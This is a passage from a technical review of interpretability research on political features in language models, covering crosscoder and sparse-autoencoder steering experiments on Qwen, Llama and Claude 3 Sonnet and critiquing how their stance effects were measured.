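| Conservative opposition | Llama | Rhetoric casting the media, Democrats and elites as enemies of conservative values | Not clear | 1 |

The feature for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, also fires on objectivism, Ayn Rand's philosophy of individual rights, so it is a mixture of the kind that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues describe. Jiralerspong and Bricken suspect that readable features that do not steer consistently are narrow parts or side effects of the broader ones. The conservative feature is the only one in the table about US party politics, and its label describes something close to a stance. But it appeared in one run and had no clear effect on the output.

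Several labels suggest the opposite of the stance their features produce. The party feature's label lists subjects that the party's critics write about, but turning the feature up produces the party's own line. "Debt trap" is a critics' phrase for Chinese lending. When the researchers turned that feature up and asked Qwen what was on its mind, its answer praised the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme.

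One explanation is that the features detect sensitive topics, and later layers of Qwen respond to them with the official position. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, proposes more generally that a model first detects a subject, and a learned policy then determines whether the model refuses, gives a slanted answer or reports the facts. On this view, the party feature could respond to a topic in the input and still change the stance of the output.

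### The steering test

Jiralerspong and Bricken used additive steering, where a strength of 1 equals the feature's highest activation on the training text. They tested the party feature on 30 questions about sensitive Chinese subjects, at strengths from −4 to 4, and the American exceptionalism feature on 30 questions about the United States, at strengths from −10 to 10. Claude Opus 4.1 rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how far it followed the relevant narrative. It also rated coherence separately, because gibberish might otherwise have looked like an answer with less propaganda.

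In Qwen, turning the party feature up moved answers towards the party's positions, and turning it down moved them away. In Llama, turning up the American exceptionalism feature steadily increased claims of American superiority. Average coherence stayed high in both cases. Neither feature had much effect in the other model.

Unsteered Qwen declined to answer when asked about 4 June 1989, the date of the Tiananmen Square crackdown. When steered at −1.5, it described largely peaceful protests, the use of the military and reports of civilian casualties. At +2, it said the government had acted to maintain "social stability and national unity".

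But the rating scale mixes refusal with stance. A refusal scores 3, an open discussion 1 and obvious propaganda 5, so a fall from 3 to 1 may only mean that Qwen answered a question it would otherwise have refused. A question about Hong Kong's democracy gives better evidence of a change in stance, because unsteered Qwen answered it with the official line. Steered at −0.5, it instead wrote that changes in 2021 had limited political pluralism and that the authorities had used the National Security Law to prosecute critics.

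In one example, Llama was asked which nation stands as the pinnacle of human achievement. Without steering, it suggested Singapore, Norway, Switzerland, Finland and Canada. With steering at +0.5, it put the United States first in economic power, military power, innovation, human rights and several other areas.

Suppressing the American exceptionalism feature in Llama had no notable effect, according to Anthropic's research summary *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026). There was probably little to suppress, since unsteered Llama already gives fairly balanced answers about the United States. Unsteered Qwen often refuses or follows the party line, so suppression has more to change. Steering the party feature in either direction changed Qwen's answers, which is some evidence that the feature contributes to its ordinary answers. The Llama result shows only that amplifying the feature can make the model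 boast about America, which is weaker evidence about how it normally behaves.

Frank also tried to remove censorship from Qwen3 8B, but with a dense direction, the mean difference between activations for 24 party-sensitive prompts and 24 controls about other subjects. Subtracting it stopped the refusals but introduced factual errors. Of 96 answers, 39% described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, another 20% gave a wrong date, and only 1% were accurate. Frank concludes that Qwen's political direction is entangled with its knowledge of the events. In three other models, subtracting such a direction produced no answers about the wrong event.

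The Qwen damage may partly come from the strength of the intervention. A strength of 1 fully ablates the component along the direction, but Frank used strengths from 2 to 20, which reverse it. The direction also contrasts party-sensitive subjects with other subjects, so it must contain a lot of information about the topic. Jiralerspong and Bricken's feature seems to leave more of the topic intact when turned down, although the two studies used different prompts and strengths, and neither rated the other's answers.

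### Topic and stance together

The researchers also steered the models on prompts about other countries, to check that the features did not represent propaganda or national pride in general. With the party feature turned up, Qwen started to write about the Communist Party when asked about another country. With the American exceptionalism feature turned up, Llama responded to "Describe Italy" by calling the United States a global superpower and a land of freedom and opportunity.

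In the Italy example, steering made Llama switch to the United States and praise it, so the direction seems to carry both national pride and the United States as a topic. A feature for national pride alone should have made Llama praise Italy, and a feature for the topic alone should have produced a neutral description of America. But the example used a strength of 5, and the answer soon fell into a loop about the world's most powerful military. Steering this strong shows what the direction can force into the text, and the United States might come up much less at moderate strengths.

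These tests show how the features affect output, but not what makes them fire. A two-by-two test would give Llama passages praising and criticizing the United States, and passages doing the same for Italy. If the feature fired equally on praise and criticism of the United States, it would track a topic in the input even though it produces praise in the output. Its label, which mentions "comparative or descriptive claims about nations", fits this. The same test on Qwen would compare a state media editorial about Xinjiang with a human rights report about it.

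### Stability across training runs

A dictionary depends on the random seed used in training, so a feature that appears in only one run may be an accident of that run. Of the five runs, one reserved 1% of the dictionary for each model, one reserved 3%, and three reserved 5% with different random seeds. The party feature appeared in all five runs. The American exceptionalism feature appeared in four and was missing from one of the 5% runs. Among the narrower Chinese features, debt-trap diplomacy appeared in three runs, and Taiwan and Hong Kong appeared in two each.

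Narrow features seem more likely to appear when the reserved set is larger. The 1% run produced none of them, and the 3% run produced only the Chinese lending feature. An ordinary crosscoder produced a version of the party feature, but it ranked 1,898th by how exclusive to one model the features appeared, so a search of only the top thousand would have missed it.

The counts also depend on what qualifies as the same feature. The labels for the party feature range from "politically sensitive topics concerning China" in one run to authoritarian governments in general in another, and a further label from the same family includes Cuba, Ethiopia and North Korea among its examples. In the 3% run, the closest match to American exceptionalism was a feature for political rhetoric and strong claims about American politics and achievements, while in the 1% run the label was explicitly about American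 superiority. Five out of five is good evidence that Qwen's reserved features include something about Chinese politics and repression, but weaker evidence that the same feature, with the same effect on stance, returns every time.

### What "exclusive" means

Jiralerspong and Bricken checked exclusivity with a second method that does not use the crosscoder. They trained a map that translates activations from one model into the other, and used it to translate a feature's decoder direction. They then steered the first model with the original direction and the second with the translation, using open prompts such as "Tell me something". Claude rated the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5, and the score is

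exclusivity = 6 − similarity

The party feature, the three narrower Chinese features and American exceptionalism all scored 5, the maximum. However, a feature also scores 5 when the translation fails. For example, steering with a Llama feature for floating islands made Llama write about them, while the translated direction made Qwen repeat that "the user is the user". Claude rated the effects as completely different, although Qwen very likely has some representation of islands. Other features with the maximum score concern hiking trails and severe winter weather in Llama, and leap years and the web framework Django in Qwen.

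A possible flaw in the translation could produce such failures. The map multiplies the direction by a matrix and then adds a fixed offset. An offset makes sense when translating a whole activation, but with a direction it adds the same vector to every feature. In three of the researchers' five examples, Qwen drifted into talk about "the user", although the features concerned floating islands, question-and-answer dialogue and legal language. A shared offset would explain this, though strong steering often causes repetition anyway. The same flaw could also explain why the political features did almost nothing in the other model, if the researchers used translated directions there too.

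Reserving places for exclusive features can also create them, because training pushes the crosscoder to use all 6,553 places however similar the two models are. Both reserved sets contained features for hacking, violence, sexual content and manipulation, which both models clearly represent. Training a dedicated feature crosscoder on two models that differ only in their random seed would show how many exclusive features the method finds when the models have learned almost the same things.

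In *SharedSAE*, by contrast, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary on four base models of about 1 billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. All four models used most of the features about equally, and the dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate dictionaries did. This training rewards shared features, while the design with reserved places guarantees exclusive ones, so neither gives a neutral estimate of how much two models have in common. A shared feature's effect on the output also agreed only moderately between models, with an average correlation of 0.48, so two models may represent the same concept but use it differently.

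Jiralerspong and Bricken similarly claim only that Llama has no direct linear counterpart to Qwen's direction for the party's positions, not that it has no information about them. Llama does have a feature labelled "Chinese Communist Party" in Neuronpedia's atlas. Frank's probes add some evidence from another American model, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. A probe trained on five party-sensitive subjects identified a sixth with 99% accuracy at the best layer, or 83% averaged over the middle layers. The test had only 48 prompts, and the probe might have detected China or the party rather than political sensitivity, but either would show that the model represents the subject.

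### Where the features could come from

Finding a feature in one company's model does not show that the company put it there on purpose. Anthropic states that the method does not determine whether a feature came from a deliberate training decision or was an unintended result of the data. A model trained on a lot of Chinese state media could learn the official line on Taiwan without anyone intending it. Llama could learn American exceptionalism from American websites in the same way.

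A second comparison, between DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, found another party feature in the DeepSeek model. It also worked in both directions. Jiralerspong and Bricken present it as a replication in a separate Chinese model, but DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3 8B. Both versions of the feature could come from the same pre-training, so the second is not independent evidence about Chinese models in general.

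Frank found large differences between models from different Chinese companies. When asked sensitive questions in Chinese, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B used the party's framing in 94% of its answers. Zhipu's GLM-4 9B never did, and 88% of its answers were accurate. An American model showed similar behaviour in a wider screen. Amazon's Nova censored party-sensitive prompts 38 percentage points more often than matching prompts about other countries, which Frank suggests may reflect its training data.

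Comparing Qwen3 8B with its base model would be a more direct way to find out when the party feature arose. If the base model already had the feature, it could not have originated in later training to follow instructions. However, Jiralerspong and Bricken report that their method works poorly for this kind of comparison, because matching features tend to appear on both sides.

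## Steering political features in Claude 3 Sonnet

In October 2024, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic published a study that tested several political features on the same questions about abortion and immigration, whereas Jiralerspong and Bricken later gave each feature questions about its own subject. The 2024 study therefore shows how steering a feature for one issue affects answers on another, and it is still the main quantitative test of political features in a large commercial model. Steering a pro-life feature had a large effect on Claude 3 Sonnet's answers about abortion. It also changed the answers about immigration much more than steering an immigration feature did.

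### The questions and the usable range

The researchers steered 29 features one at a time, with a "steering factor" between −20 and 20. They used four kinds of multiple-choice questions: MMLU (general knowledge), PubMedQA (biomedical research), BBQ (social stereotypes), and opinion questions on abortion and immigration.

MMLU accuracy stayed roughly stable at steering factors between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The limits were the same for all 29 features and mostly the same on PubMedQA. Anthropic calls this range the "sweet spot" and draws its political results from it.

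If the steering factor is a multiple of a feature's highest activation, as in Templeton and colleagues' work, even the usable range extends far beyond the values that ordinary text produces. Templeton and colleagues usually needed such values to get interesting results. They suspect this is because related features normally activate together, while steering changes only one.

Exam scores may not reflect changes in what a model writes. In one example, the researchers turned up a feature for awareness of gender bias while Claude completed a sentence about asking a nurse a question. At factor 5, Claude completed the sentence and added an unrequested note about pronouns, but at 12 it wrote about men in elementary teaching instead. The range of usable steering factors may also differ between models. O'Brien and colleagues steered Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, towards refusing harmful requests,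 and its benchmark scores fell.

The political questions come from a large collection that a language model wrote. According to *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling, Desmond and colleagues, 2024), each topic usually has 500 statements that express a view and 500 that express the opposite, and the model has to say whether it would make each statement. If Anthropic's subset kept this balance, a model that always said yes, always said no or picked at random would give the anti-abortion answer half the time.

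Claude answered each question ten times, which Anthropic acknowledges leaves some noise. The appendix's percentages for a related experiment are all multiples of 0.05, which suggests 2,000 answers per condition, or 200 questions. With 2,000 answers per setting, the standard error from sampling for a difference between two settings would be at most about 1.6 points, much smaller than most of the reported effects.

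### What each feature changed

The table shows how the share of conservative answers changed as the factor rose from −5 to 5, so it combines the effects of turning a feature down and up.

| Feature | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-life, anti-abortion | +50 | +21.6 |
| Left-wing politics | −47 | −25 (from 25% to near 0) |
| Political neutrality | +18 (from 32% to 50%) | +24 |
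| Discrimination awareness | Not stated | −25 |
| Immigrants taking jobs | Not stated | 3.9 (direction not stated) |

Anthropic reports these changes as percentages, but they appear to be percentage points. Steering with the left-wing feature reduced anti-immigration answers from 25% to near zero, which Anthropic describes in a caption as a 25% decrease. The relative decrease would be close to 100%.

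The pro-life result is good evidence that a single feature can change a stance. Unless the score started near zero, a rise of 50 points takes it well above half, which a model that ignored the content of the statements could not reach. The left-wing feature's description refers only to mentions of left-wing politics, but turning it up moved answers to the left on both issues. A feature that seems to track ideology as a topic in the input can therefore affect stance in the output, though two issues are too few to show that it does so across politics in general.

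### Why an abortion feature moved immigration answers

According to the numbers in the study's text, the left-wing, discrimination and neutrality features all had larger effects on immigration answers than the pro-life feature, although a caption describes the pro-life feature's effect as the largest. Surprisingly, the pro-life feature had over five times the effect of the feature about immigrants taking jobs.

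Part of that gap may come from the immigration feature being weak. It responds to one claim, and turning it up might activate rebuttals as well as the claim itself. It could also be one of the features that, as Arad and colleagues found, reflect the input but barely affect the output. If the steering factor multiplies each feature's own maximum activation, the same factor may also push some features harder than others. Comparing the pro-life feature's effects on two topics avoids this problem because the push is the same. It moved abortion answers by 50 points and immigration answers by 21.6, so about 43% of the effect carried over to immigration.

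One explanation is that the pro-life direction includes a general conservative component. This is plausible because Zhang and colleagues found general political neurons in smaller models. If so, steering should also move answers to the right on guns, taxes and climate. Removing what the direction shares with other conservative features should eliminate most of the immigration effect but leave much of the abortion effect.

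The feature's label could also be too narrow. The feature might respond to social conservatism, with abortion as its most common example, or to moral disapproval of any kind. Anthropic says the feature does not appear to fire in contexts about immigration, which counts against social conservatism. A better check would run the model on arguments for and against immigration that never mention abortion, and record even weak activations of the feature. Amplifying the feature and asking the model about banning handguns would help test the moral disapproval reading. Support for a ban should rise if the feature represents disapproval and fall if it represents conservatism.

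A third possibility is that the feature concerns only abortion and later layers supply the link to immigration. In American political text, people who oppose abortion often oppose immigration too. A model trained on that text could learn to predict one view from the other. Steering the feature would then make Claude answer like someone who holds both views.

Fine-tuning experiments show that such links can easily affect a model. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 answers about economics. Right-leaning answers moved the model to the right on subjects such as criminal justice and the environment, and left-leaning answers moved it to the left. Putting five of the training examples in a prompt tended to move the original model in the same direction, but less.

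Graham and colleagues don't settle what causes the spillover, but one of their results shows that ideology can't explain all of it. When asked about a fork in the road, the models trained on left-leaning economics chose left more often, and those trained on right-leaning economics chose right slightly more often. A similar difference appeared for port and starboard but not for east and west. Political ideology has no bearing on which way to turn at a fork, so this part of the spillover probably comes from associations between words.

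To separate a learned link from a conservative component, researchers could steer the pro-life feature while the prompt describes someone who opposes abortion but welcomes refugees. If later layers infer the immigration view from the abortion view, the description should weaken steering's effect on the immigration views the model expresses. If the feature's direction contains a conservative component, steering should still shift them to the right. The two explanations overlap, though, because any shared component probably also comes from correlations in the training text, so the test could only show where in the model the link arises.

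Steering may have made Claude's answers depend less on the statements, a simpler possibility that Anthropic does not discuss. With the left-wing feature at −5, 25% of Claude's answers were anti-immigration. From a similar baseline, any tendency to agree with everything or choose at random would raise the score towards 50%. An increase of 21.6 points would take it to about 47%.

Something similar may have happened in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), which trained two copies of Qwen2.5 32B Instruct, one to support coastal teams and the other southern teams. On eight of nine political questions, the original model put at least 95% of its probability on a single rating. The trained copies spread their probability more widely, so their answers became less certain. The centre of their ratings moved significantly only in some cases, so this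 loss of certainty should be distinguished from a new political lean.

Claude's stable MMLU scores make random guessing less likely, but they don't rule out a tendency to agree with opinion statements. The 29 features include three for agreement, and steering with them would show how much this tendency affects the political scores. An unrelated feature, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, would be another control. If steering with it also moved immigration answers by 20 points, the pro-life result would not need a political explanation.

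*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) reports that a feature's decoder direction and the features that fire alongside it help predict the side effects of steering before any steering is done. The pattern differed between models, so a rule learned on a small open model might not apply to Claude.

### Whether an even split is neutral

Anthropic interprets the neutrality feature's score of 50% on abortion as neutrality on the issue. This is plausible, since Claude may have leaned left to begin with and the feature may have moved it to the middle. But very different behaviours can produce the same score:

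| Behaviour | Likely pattern over ten answers |
|---|---|
| Choosing at random | About five yes answers to every statement |
| Agreeing with everything | Ten yes answers to every statement |
| Holding a mixed position | Mostly yes to some statements from each side, mostly no to others |

The study collected ten answers to every question, so its data could distinguish these cases. Only the average appears in the results.

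A problem with this collection of questions is that a model can agree with statements from both sides. Miehling and colleagues estimated that Llama 3 8B Instruct gave the liberal answer 99% of the time on statements about being liberal, and the conservative answer 58% of the time on statements about being conservative. If both sets measured the same lean, the second score should have been close to 1%. A score near half on one set is therefore weak evidence of how a model would respond to differently worded statements.

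Averages across issues can mislead in the same way. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most models looked moderate compared with US legislators on a single left-right scale, but many of them took strongly partisan positions on individual issues. Mistral Large, for example, was liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing.

The format also requires a choice, so a model that is neutral on an issue such as abortion has no good answer. BBQ, by contrast, includes an "unknown" option, which is correct when the text doesn't give enough information. Two other features, for impartiality and multiple perspectives, lowered bias scores in all nine BBQ categories. The impartiality feature also slightly reduced accuracy, perhaps because Claude chose "unknown" when the text did give the answer.

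Anthropic later adopted a different measure of political neutrality. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had started to rate models for even-handedness and wanted Claude to describe opposing views well enough to pass an "Ideological Turing Test". Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97% and Llama 4 66%.

This measure compares pairs of written answers, so it can detect differences that a forced choice would miss, but it can also rate evasive answers as balanced. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes graded a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded neutral but did not do what the user had asked. If steering a feature made Claude vague, its answers could score well for the same reason.

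### Prompts had similar side effects

Durmus and colleagues also tried to change Claude's answers with prompts that told it what to believe. They wrote five prompts on each issue and tested each one on both sets of questions. Two tables in the appendix have their captions swapped, so the values here follow the row labels.

| Prompt | Anti-abortion answers (%) | Anti-immigration answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
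| Strongly for abortion rights | 13.05 | 40.85 |
| Generally for abortion rights | 12.8 | 16.3 |
| Mixed feelings about abortion | 46.5 | 34.2 |
| Generally against abortion | 83.0 | 51.45 |
| Strongly against abortion | 68.05 | 48.45 |
| Strongly for immigration | 38.7 | 6.4 |
| Generally for immigration | 29.6 | 4.3 |
| Balanced view of immigration | 50.65 | 24.2 |
| Cautious about immigration | 51.85 | 51.9 |
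| Strongly against immigration | 51.0 | 55.2 |

The two "generally" prompts on abortion differ by about 70 points on abortion and 35 on immigration, so half of the effect carried over to immigration, close to the pro-life feature's 43%. The prompts never mentioned immigration, which makes it less likely that the spillover came from a badly labelled feature. Either a learned link between the issues or a problem with the questions would explain the spillover.

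The "strongly" prompts fit an ideological explanation less well. Their results differ by 55 points on abortion but by less than 8 on immigration. The prompt strongly supporting abortion rights produced many more anti-immigration answers than the milder version, though a more committed left-wing persona should give fewer. The prompt also included an instruction to emphasise bodily autonomy, which is hard to follow when answering a question about immigration, so some of the answers may have been erratic.

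None of the cross-issue scores is above 52%. About 51% of Claude's answers were anti-abortion whether the prompt described a balanced view of immigration or strong opposition to it, so a score near 50% is poor evidence that a prompt made Claude conservative on the other issue. The low scores of 16.3% and 29.6% look more like a consistent left-wing persona. But the tables have no row for Claude without a prompt, and it might score about as low without one.

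The mixed-feelings prompt gave Claude a definite position, that abortion should be legal with restrictions such as parental notification, yet 46.5% of the resulting answers were anti-abortion. That split is almost as even as the one the neutrality feature produced, so an even split need not mean the absence of a position.

If Claude inferred a political identity from a prompt, it may have exaggerated the views that go with it. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) compared models' estimates of party positions with survey answers from Democrats and Republicans. The models mostly placed Republicans too far to the right and Democrats too far to the left. Positions on two issues could therefore be more strongly linked in a model than among voters.

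Anthropic concludes that prompting and feature steering had comparable effects and side effects, and that neither was clearly better. On immigration, however, the prompts moved answers over a range of about 51 points, compared with 3.9 for the immigration feature. Prompting is also much simpler because it does not require an SAE. *Mind the coherence gap*, a follow-up on non-political tasks, compared prompts with Goodfire's automatic feature-steering tool, which had trouble keeping Llama's text coherent.

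### Missing comparisons and later tests

The study did not test dense steering vectors, so it can't show whether a dictionary helps to change political answers. Templeton and colleagues had made a small, informal comparison of vectors and features in the same model. For each of seven concepts, none of them a political ideology or party, they built a vector from one or two positive and negative examples. The vector worked about as well as the feature for gender bias and agreement, but only the feature worked for the other five, which included secrecy and errors in code. The researchers warn that vectors built from more examples might match or beat features.

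*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) tested dense vectors on two smaller chat models, using many questions from the collection Anthropic used. One of its 40 datasets asked whether abortion should be illegal. In several datasets, steering moved almost half of the answers the wrong way. The effect often depended on whether the intended answer was "yes" or "no", or whether it came first or second, even though the researchers had balanced both. There could be similar reversals behind Anthropic's averages, and a breakdown by question would show any.

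Anthropic also steered the whole prompt, including the user's question, so the pro-life feature could have changed how Claude interpreted a statement about abortion as well as how it answered. Steering only the answer would separate these effects. Every political question was multiple choice, so the results don't show whether steering would make Claude argue against abortion in an essay or give a biased summary of the debate.

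Templeton and colleagues list a feature for criticism of left-wing politics and Democrats, and another for criticism of right-wing politics and Republicans, both from their dictionary of 1 million features. Steering the model with each feature on the same questions would have compared left and right more fairly. Outside researchers can't run this experiment because Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary.

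No one seems to have published a similar test of political features in a newer frontier model. In the closest later experiment, Tam steered political features in the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B and included a dense probe direction for comparison. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, was the company's first system card to use interpretability tools in its evaluations. The bias evaluations that Anthropic published in June 2026 still included political even-handedness and BBQ.

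## Feature steering compared with dense vectors on political prompts

Steering Llama 3.1 8B Instruct along a party probe's direction made it argue for and against the same policy, while steering it along single political SAE features left its answers balanced. Tam reported the first result in *The Amplifying Mirror* and the second in *The Neutral Mask*, but used different prompts and units of steering strength, so the contrast is not a fair test of the two methods. Kabir and colleagues tested a dense vector and a feature-based vector on the same political questions and found that results differed more between models than between methods.

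### Amplifying the party probe

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam took the probe direction learned from congressional tweets and added it to the layer 18 activation while the model completed a prompt. The added vector was 15% to 30% as long as the activation. Tam compared steering towards the Democratic side, steering towards the Republican side, and ablating the direction. The 150 prompts covered subjects the parties disagree on, such as health care, taxes and affirmative action, and each could plausibly be completed from either side.

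Tam published five examples from this set:

| Prompt | Pushed left | Pushed right | Change in stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare for All | Fairer coverage for all Americans | "a nightmare for taxpayers" | Reversal, as intended |
| $15 minimum wage | Higher earnings for 41 million workers | A cost of $1,200 per family | Reversal, as intended |
| Repealing Obamacare | A "reckless" move | Higher costs for people with existing conditions | None, both oppose repeal |
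| Packing the Supreme Court | A "grave threat" to democracy | A Trump power grab, though a 13-seat court would be legal | Roughly the wrong way round |
| Bernie Sanders | A champion of the working class | "the radical left" | Tone changes as intended |

Only two of the five examples are clear reversals in the intended direction. In the Supreme Court example, steering the model left made it oppose enlarging the court, a mainly Republican position in 2020. Tam later acknowledged that amplification sometimes had the opposite of the expected effect. Tam doesn't count how many of the 150 prompts showed a change in the model's stance, and the steering strength differs between the published examples, from 0.15 for Medicare to 0.3 for Sanders.

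The Obamacare example shows a change of style. When steered left, the model attributed its objection to Harry Reid, a former Democratic Senate leader. It made a similar objection when steered right, but cited the American Cancer Society and two other health charities.

Tam is most concerned about invented quotations. At the lowest steering strength, the rightward Medicare completion quoted Representative Mo Brooks, a Republican, predicting a tax increase of 20–30%. The model attributed the "grave threat" remark about the Supreme Court to Barack Obama. Tam could not trace the statements to the people named, and concludes that the direction contains information about who speaks for each side. This fits most of the names, but rightward steering also produced a statement from Paul Offit, a vaccine researcher known for opposing the anti-vaccine movement. Ablation also produced a false byline,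 for the law professor Jonathan Turley, so the model could invent sources without partisan steering.

Ablation had uneven results. The Sanders completion became a plain biography, and a minimum wage prompt gave balanced text. But the Medicare completion included a conservative argument about "a step back for patient care and physician autonomy", and the Obamacare completion was against repeal. Tam describes the Supreme Court result as left-leaning, although the published text calls packing the court a disaster for democracy.

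Tam suggests three explanations for the remaining lean. It could be spread throughout the model's weights, involve more than one direction, or be restored by later layers after the ablation at layer 18. A simpler possibility is that the ablation changed very little. In *The Neutral Mask*, the Instruct model's activations averaged only 0.169 along the probe direction, so removing that component would move a typical activation by about 0.17. The single-feature pushes in the same paper went up to 6. The ablated completions may therefore be close to what the model would have written without the ablation, but the published examples include no unsteered text for comparison.

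Steering with the probe also changed the model's answers to some prompts that don't mention politics. When asked about the American Dream, the model described a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates when steered left and an episode of *The Federalist Radio Hour* when steered right. When asked where to move, it suggested Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha and similar cities when steered right. Answers about cars and home energy showed no partisan difference.

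Tam takes this as evidence that the direction matters only on culturally loaded subjects. One of the three affected prompts fits this reading poorly, because the rightward answer about young people's problems stressed affordable housing and living-wage jobs, which are more typical concerns of the left. Some of these differences could be ordinary variation between samples. Steering with random directions of the same length would show how much of the difference that variation explains.

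### Steering one feature at a time

For *The Neutral Mask*, Tam steered the base and Instruct models with five features and the probe direction, each at strengths of −6, −3, 0, 3 and 6. Each model generated 360 outputs, one for every combination of direction, strength and prompt, using 12 political, scientific and everyday prompts. Two of the features were the policy features 9036 (attacks on Biden) and 19268 (progressive advocacy). Tam classed the other three as register features, although one is described as "energy/taxes/spending", which sounds more like a set of topics.

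The clearest result came from the base model on a prompt about diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in the federal government. Without steering, the model wrote that they are "not only a good idea, they are the law", but steering with feature 9036 at strength 6 made it call them "a joke". The feature's description does not mention DEI, so feature 9036 may represent broader hostility to Democratic policies as well as attacks on Biden.

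The published examples for feature 19268 are weaker evidence, because steering did not change which side the model took. Without steering, the base model already supported DEI programmes and called abortion "a right, not a privilege". With the feature turned up, it called DEI programmes "a moral imperative" and described abortion in the same words as before, but added an argument about the Hyde Amendment, a ban on federal funding for abortion.

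The Instruct model gave balanced descriptions in all the published political examples, but the features may still have influenced its choice of words. Tam noticed a small change in framing on DEI. With feature 9036 turned up, the model wrote about respecting the differences of all employees, and with feature 19268, about "historical and systemic barriers" facing marginalised groups.

A push of 6 along either feature did not make the Instruct model take a side in the published examples. Tam takes this as confirmation that alignment training has disconnected the policy features from the generated text, but a weakened link could give the same result. Raising the strength until the text became incoherent would show whether the model took a side before that point.

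Tam also argues that the steering still moved the Instruct model's internal representation, because the partisan score shifted by exactly the same amount in both models. The shifts had to be equal whatever alignment training did, because adding a fixed vector to any activation changes its score by a fixed amount, even in a model with no knowledge of politics.

### The angle between a feature and the probe

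Each score shift does say something about a feature's direction. Adding αd, where d is a feature's decoder direction scaled to length one, changes the score by α(d · ŵ). Adding the probe direction at the same strength changes it by α(ŵ · ŵ). If the added vectors are equally long, the ratio of the two shifts is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos θ = shift from the feature / shift from the probe

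At strength 6 the results were:

| Direction | Score shift | Ratio to the probe | Implied angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 12.00 | 1 | 0° |
| 9036, attacks on Biden | 1.46 | 0.12 | 83° |
| 25717, energy, taxes and spending | 1.29 | 0.11 | 84° |
| 32143, formal discourse | 0.44 | 0.04 | 88° |
| 9202, institutional voice | −1.16 | −0.10 | 96° |
| 19268, progressive advocacy | −1.28 | −0.11 | 96° |

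Feature 9036 moves the score about an eighth as far as the probe does because the two directions are almost at right angles. The feature would need a strength of about 49 to match the probe's shift at strength 6.

The ratios are more reliable than the shifts. A push of 6 along a vector of length one should change the score by 6, not 12. The shift for feature 32143 also implies an alignment of 0.073 with the probe, while Tam gives 0.027 elsewhere in the paper. If the probe vector was longer than the feature vectors, the angles would be a few degrees further from 90°.

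The 83° angle between feature 9036 and the probe direction is still far from random. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, and feature 9036's cosine is nearly eight times that. But the feature accounts for only about 1.5% of the probe direction, as measured by the squared cosine. If the five features are roughly at right angles to one another, they account for about 5% together. The rest must come from other features or from information that the dictionary misses.

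The size of the shift doesn't distinguish policy features from register features either. Feature 25717, one of Tam's register features, moves the score slightly further than the progressive advocacy feature. A large shift is therefore weak evidence that a feature will change the text's stance.

### Strength, direction or prompt format

The Instruct model reversed its stance on Medicare when steered with the probe but stayed balanced when steered with the features. The steering strengths are hard to compare because Tam used absolute distances for the features and fractions of the activation's length for the probe. A push of 6 is 30% of an activation of length 20, but 15% of one of length 40. The feature push was therefore stronger than the probe push in the earlier paper if typical activations at layer 18 are shorter than 20, and weaker if they are longer than 40. Tam doesn't give a typical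 length, though it would be easy to measure.

Steering with a feature produces only an eighth as much movement along the probe as steering with a dense vector, which could explain the difference if stance depends on that movement. However, the same push along feature 9036 reversed the base model's stance on DEI. The movement along the probe was identical in both models, so its small size can't be the whole explanation.

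Prompt format may matter most. Tam seems to have used a chat template for the Instruct model in *The Neutral Mask* but not in *The Amplifying Mirror*. In the second paper, the model continued "Medicare for All would" with a conservative argument after an ablation that probably changed the activation very little. Something other than the partisan push must therefore have made the model more likely to take sides.

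The completions in that paper include bylines, a book blurb and a podcast description, which look like continuations of web pages. Without a template, the Instruct model may have behaved much like a base model. If so, its tendency to give both sides would have been weaker even before steering.

The experiment in *The Neutral Mask* included the probe as a control, with the same strengths and prompts on both models, but the published text shows outputs only for features 9036 and 19268. Tam's unpublished probe outputs could help explain why the Instruct model resisted the features. If the probe at strength 6 made the model's outputs partisan, direction would be the best explanation. If the outputs stayed balanced, strength or format would be more likely.

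### Contrastive activation addition and steering target atoms

Kabir and colleagues compared a dense vector with a feature-based one on the same questions. The dense method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), follows each question with one answer and then with its opposite, and averages the difference in activations at the answer:

v = (1/N) Σ [x(question, liberal answer) − x(question, opposing answer)]

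The issue largely cancels out, but not in a direction learned from tweets. The second method, Steering Target Atoms (STA), builds a vector from SAE features chosen by their differences in amplitude and frequency.

The researchers tested both vectors on their 126 evaluation statements, with and without an argument attached. They multiplied each vector by values from 0 down to −5 to push the models towards conservative answers, and ran five trials. These are the average refusal rates:

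| Model | Vector | Without an argument | With an argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | CAA | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | STA | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | CAA | 7.34% | 8.10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | STA | 10.52% | 5.53% |

With either vector, Gemma's answers became steadily more conservative as steering strength increased, while Llama mainly refused more often. In a preliminary test of different layers, steering lowered the probability of a liberal answer from nearly 100% to 45% in Gemma, but only from 96% to 80% in Llama.

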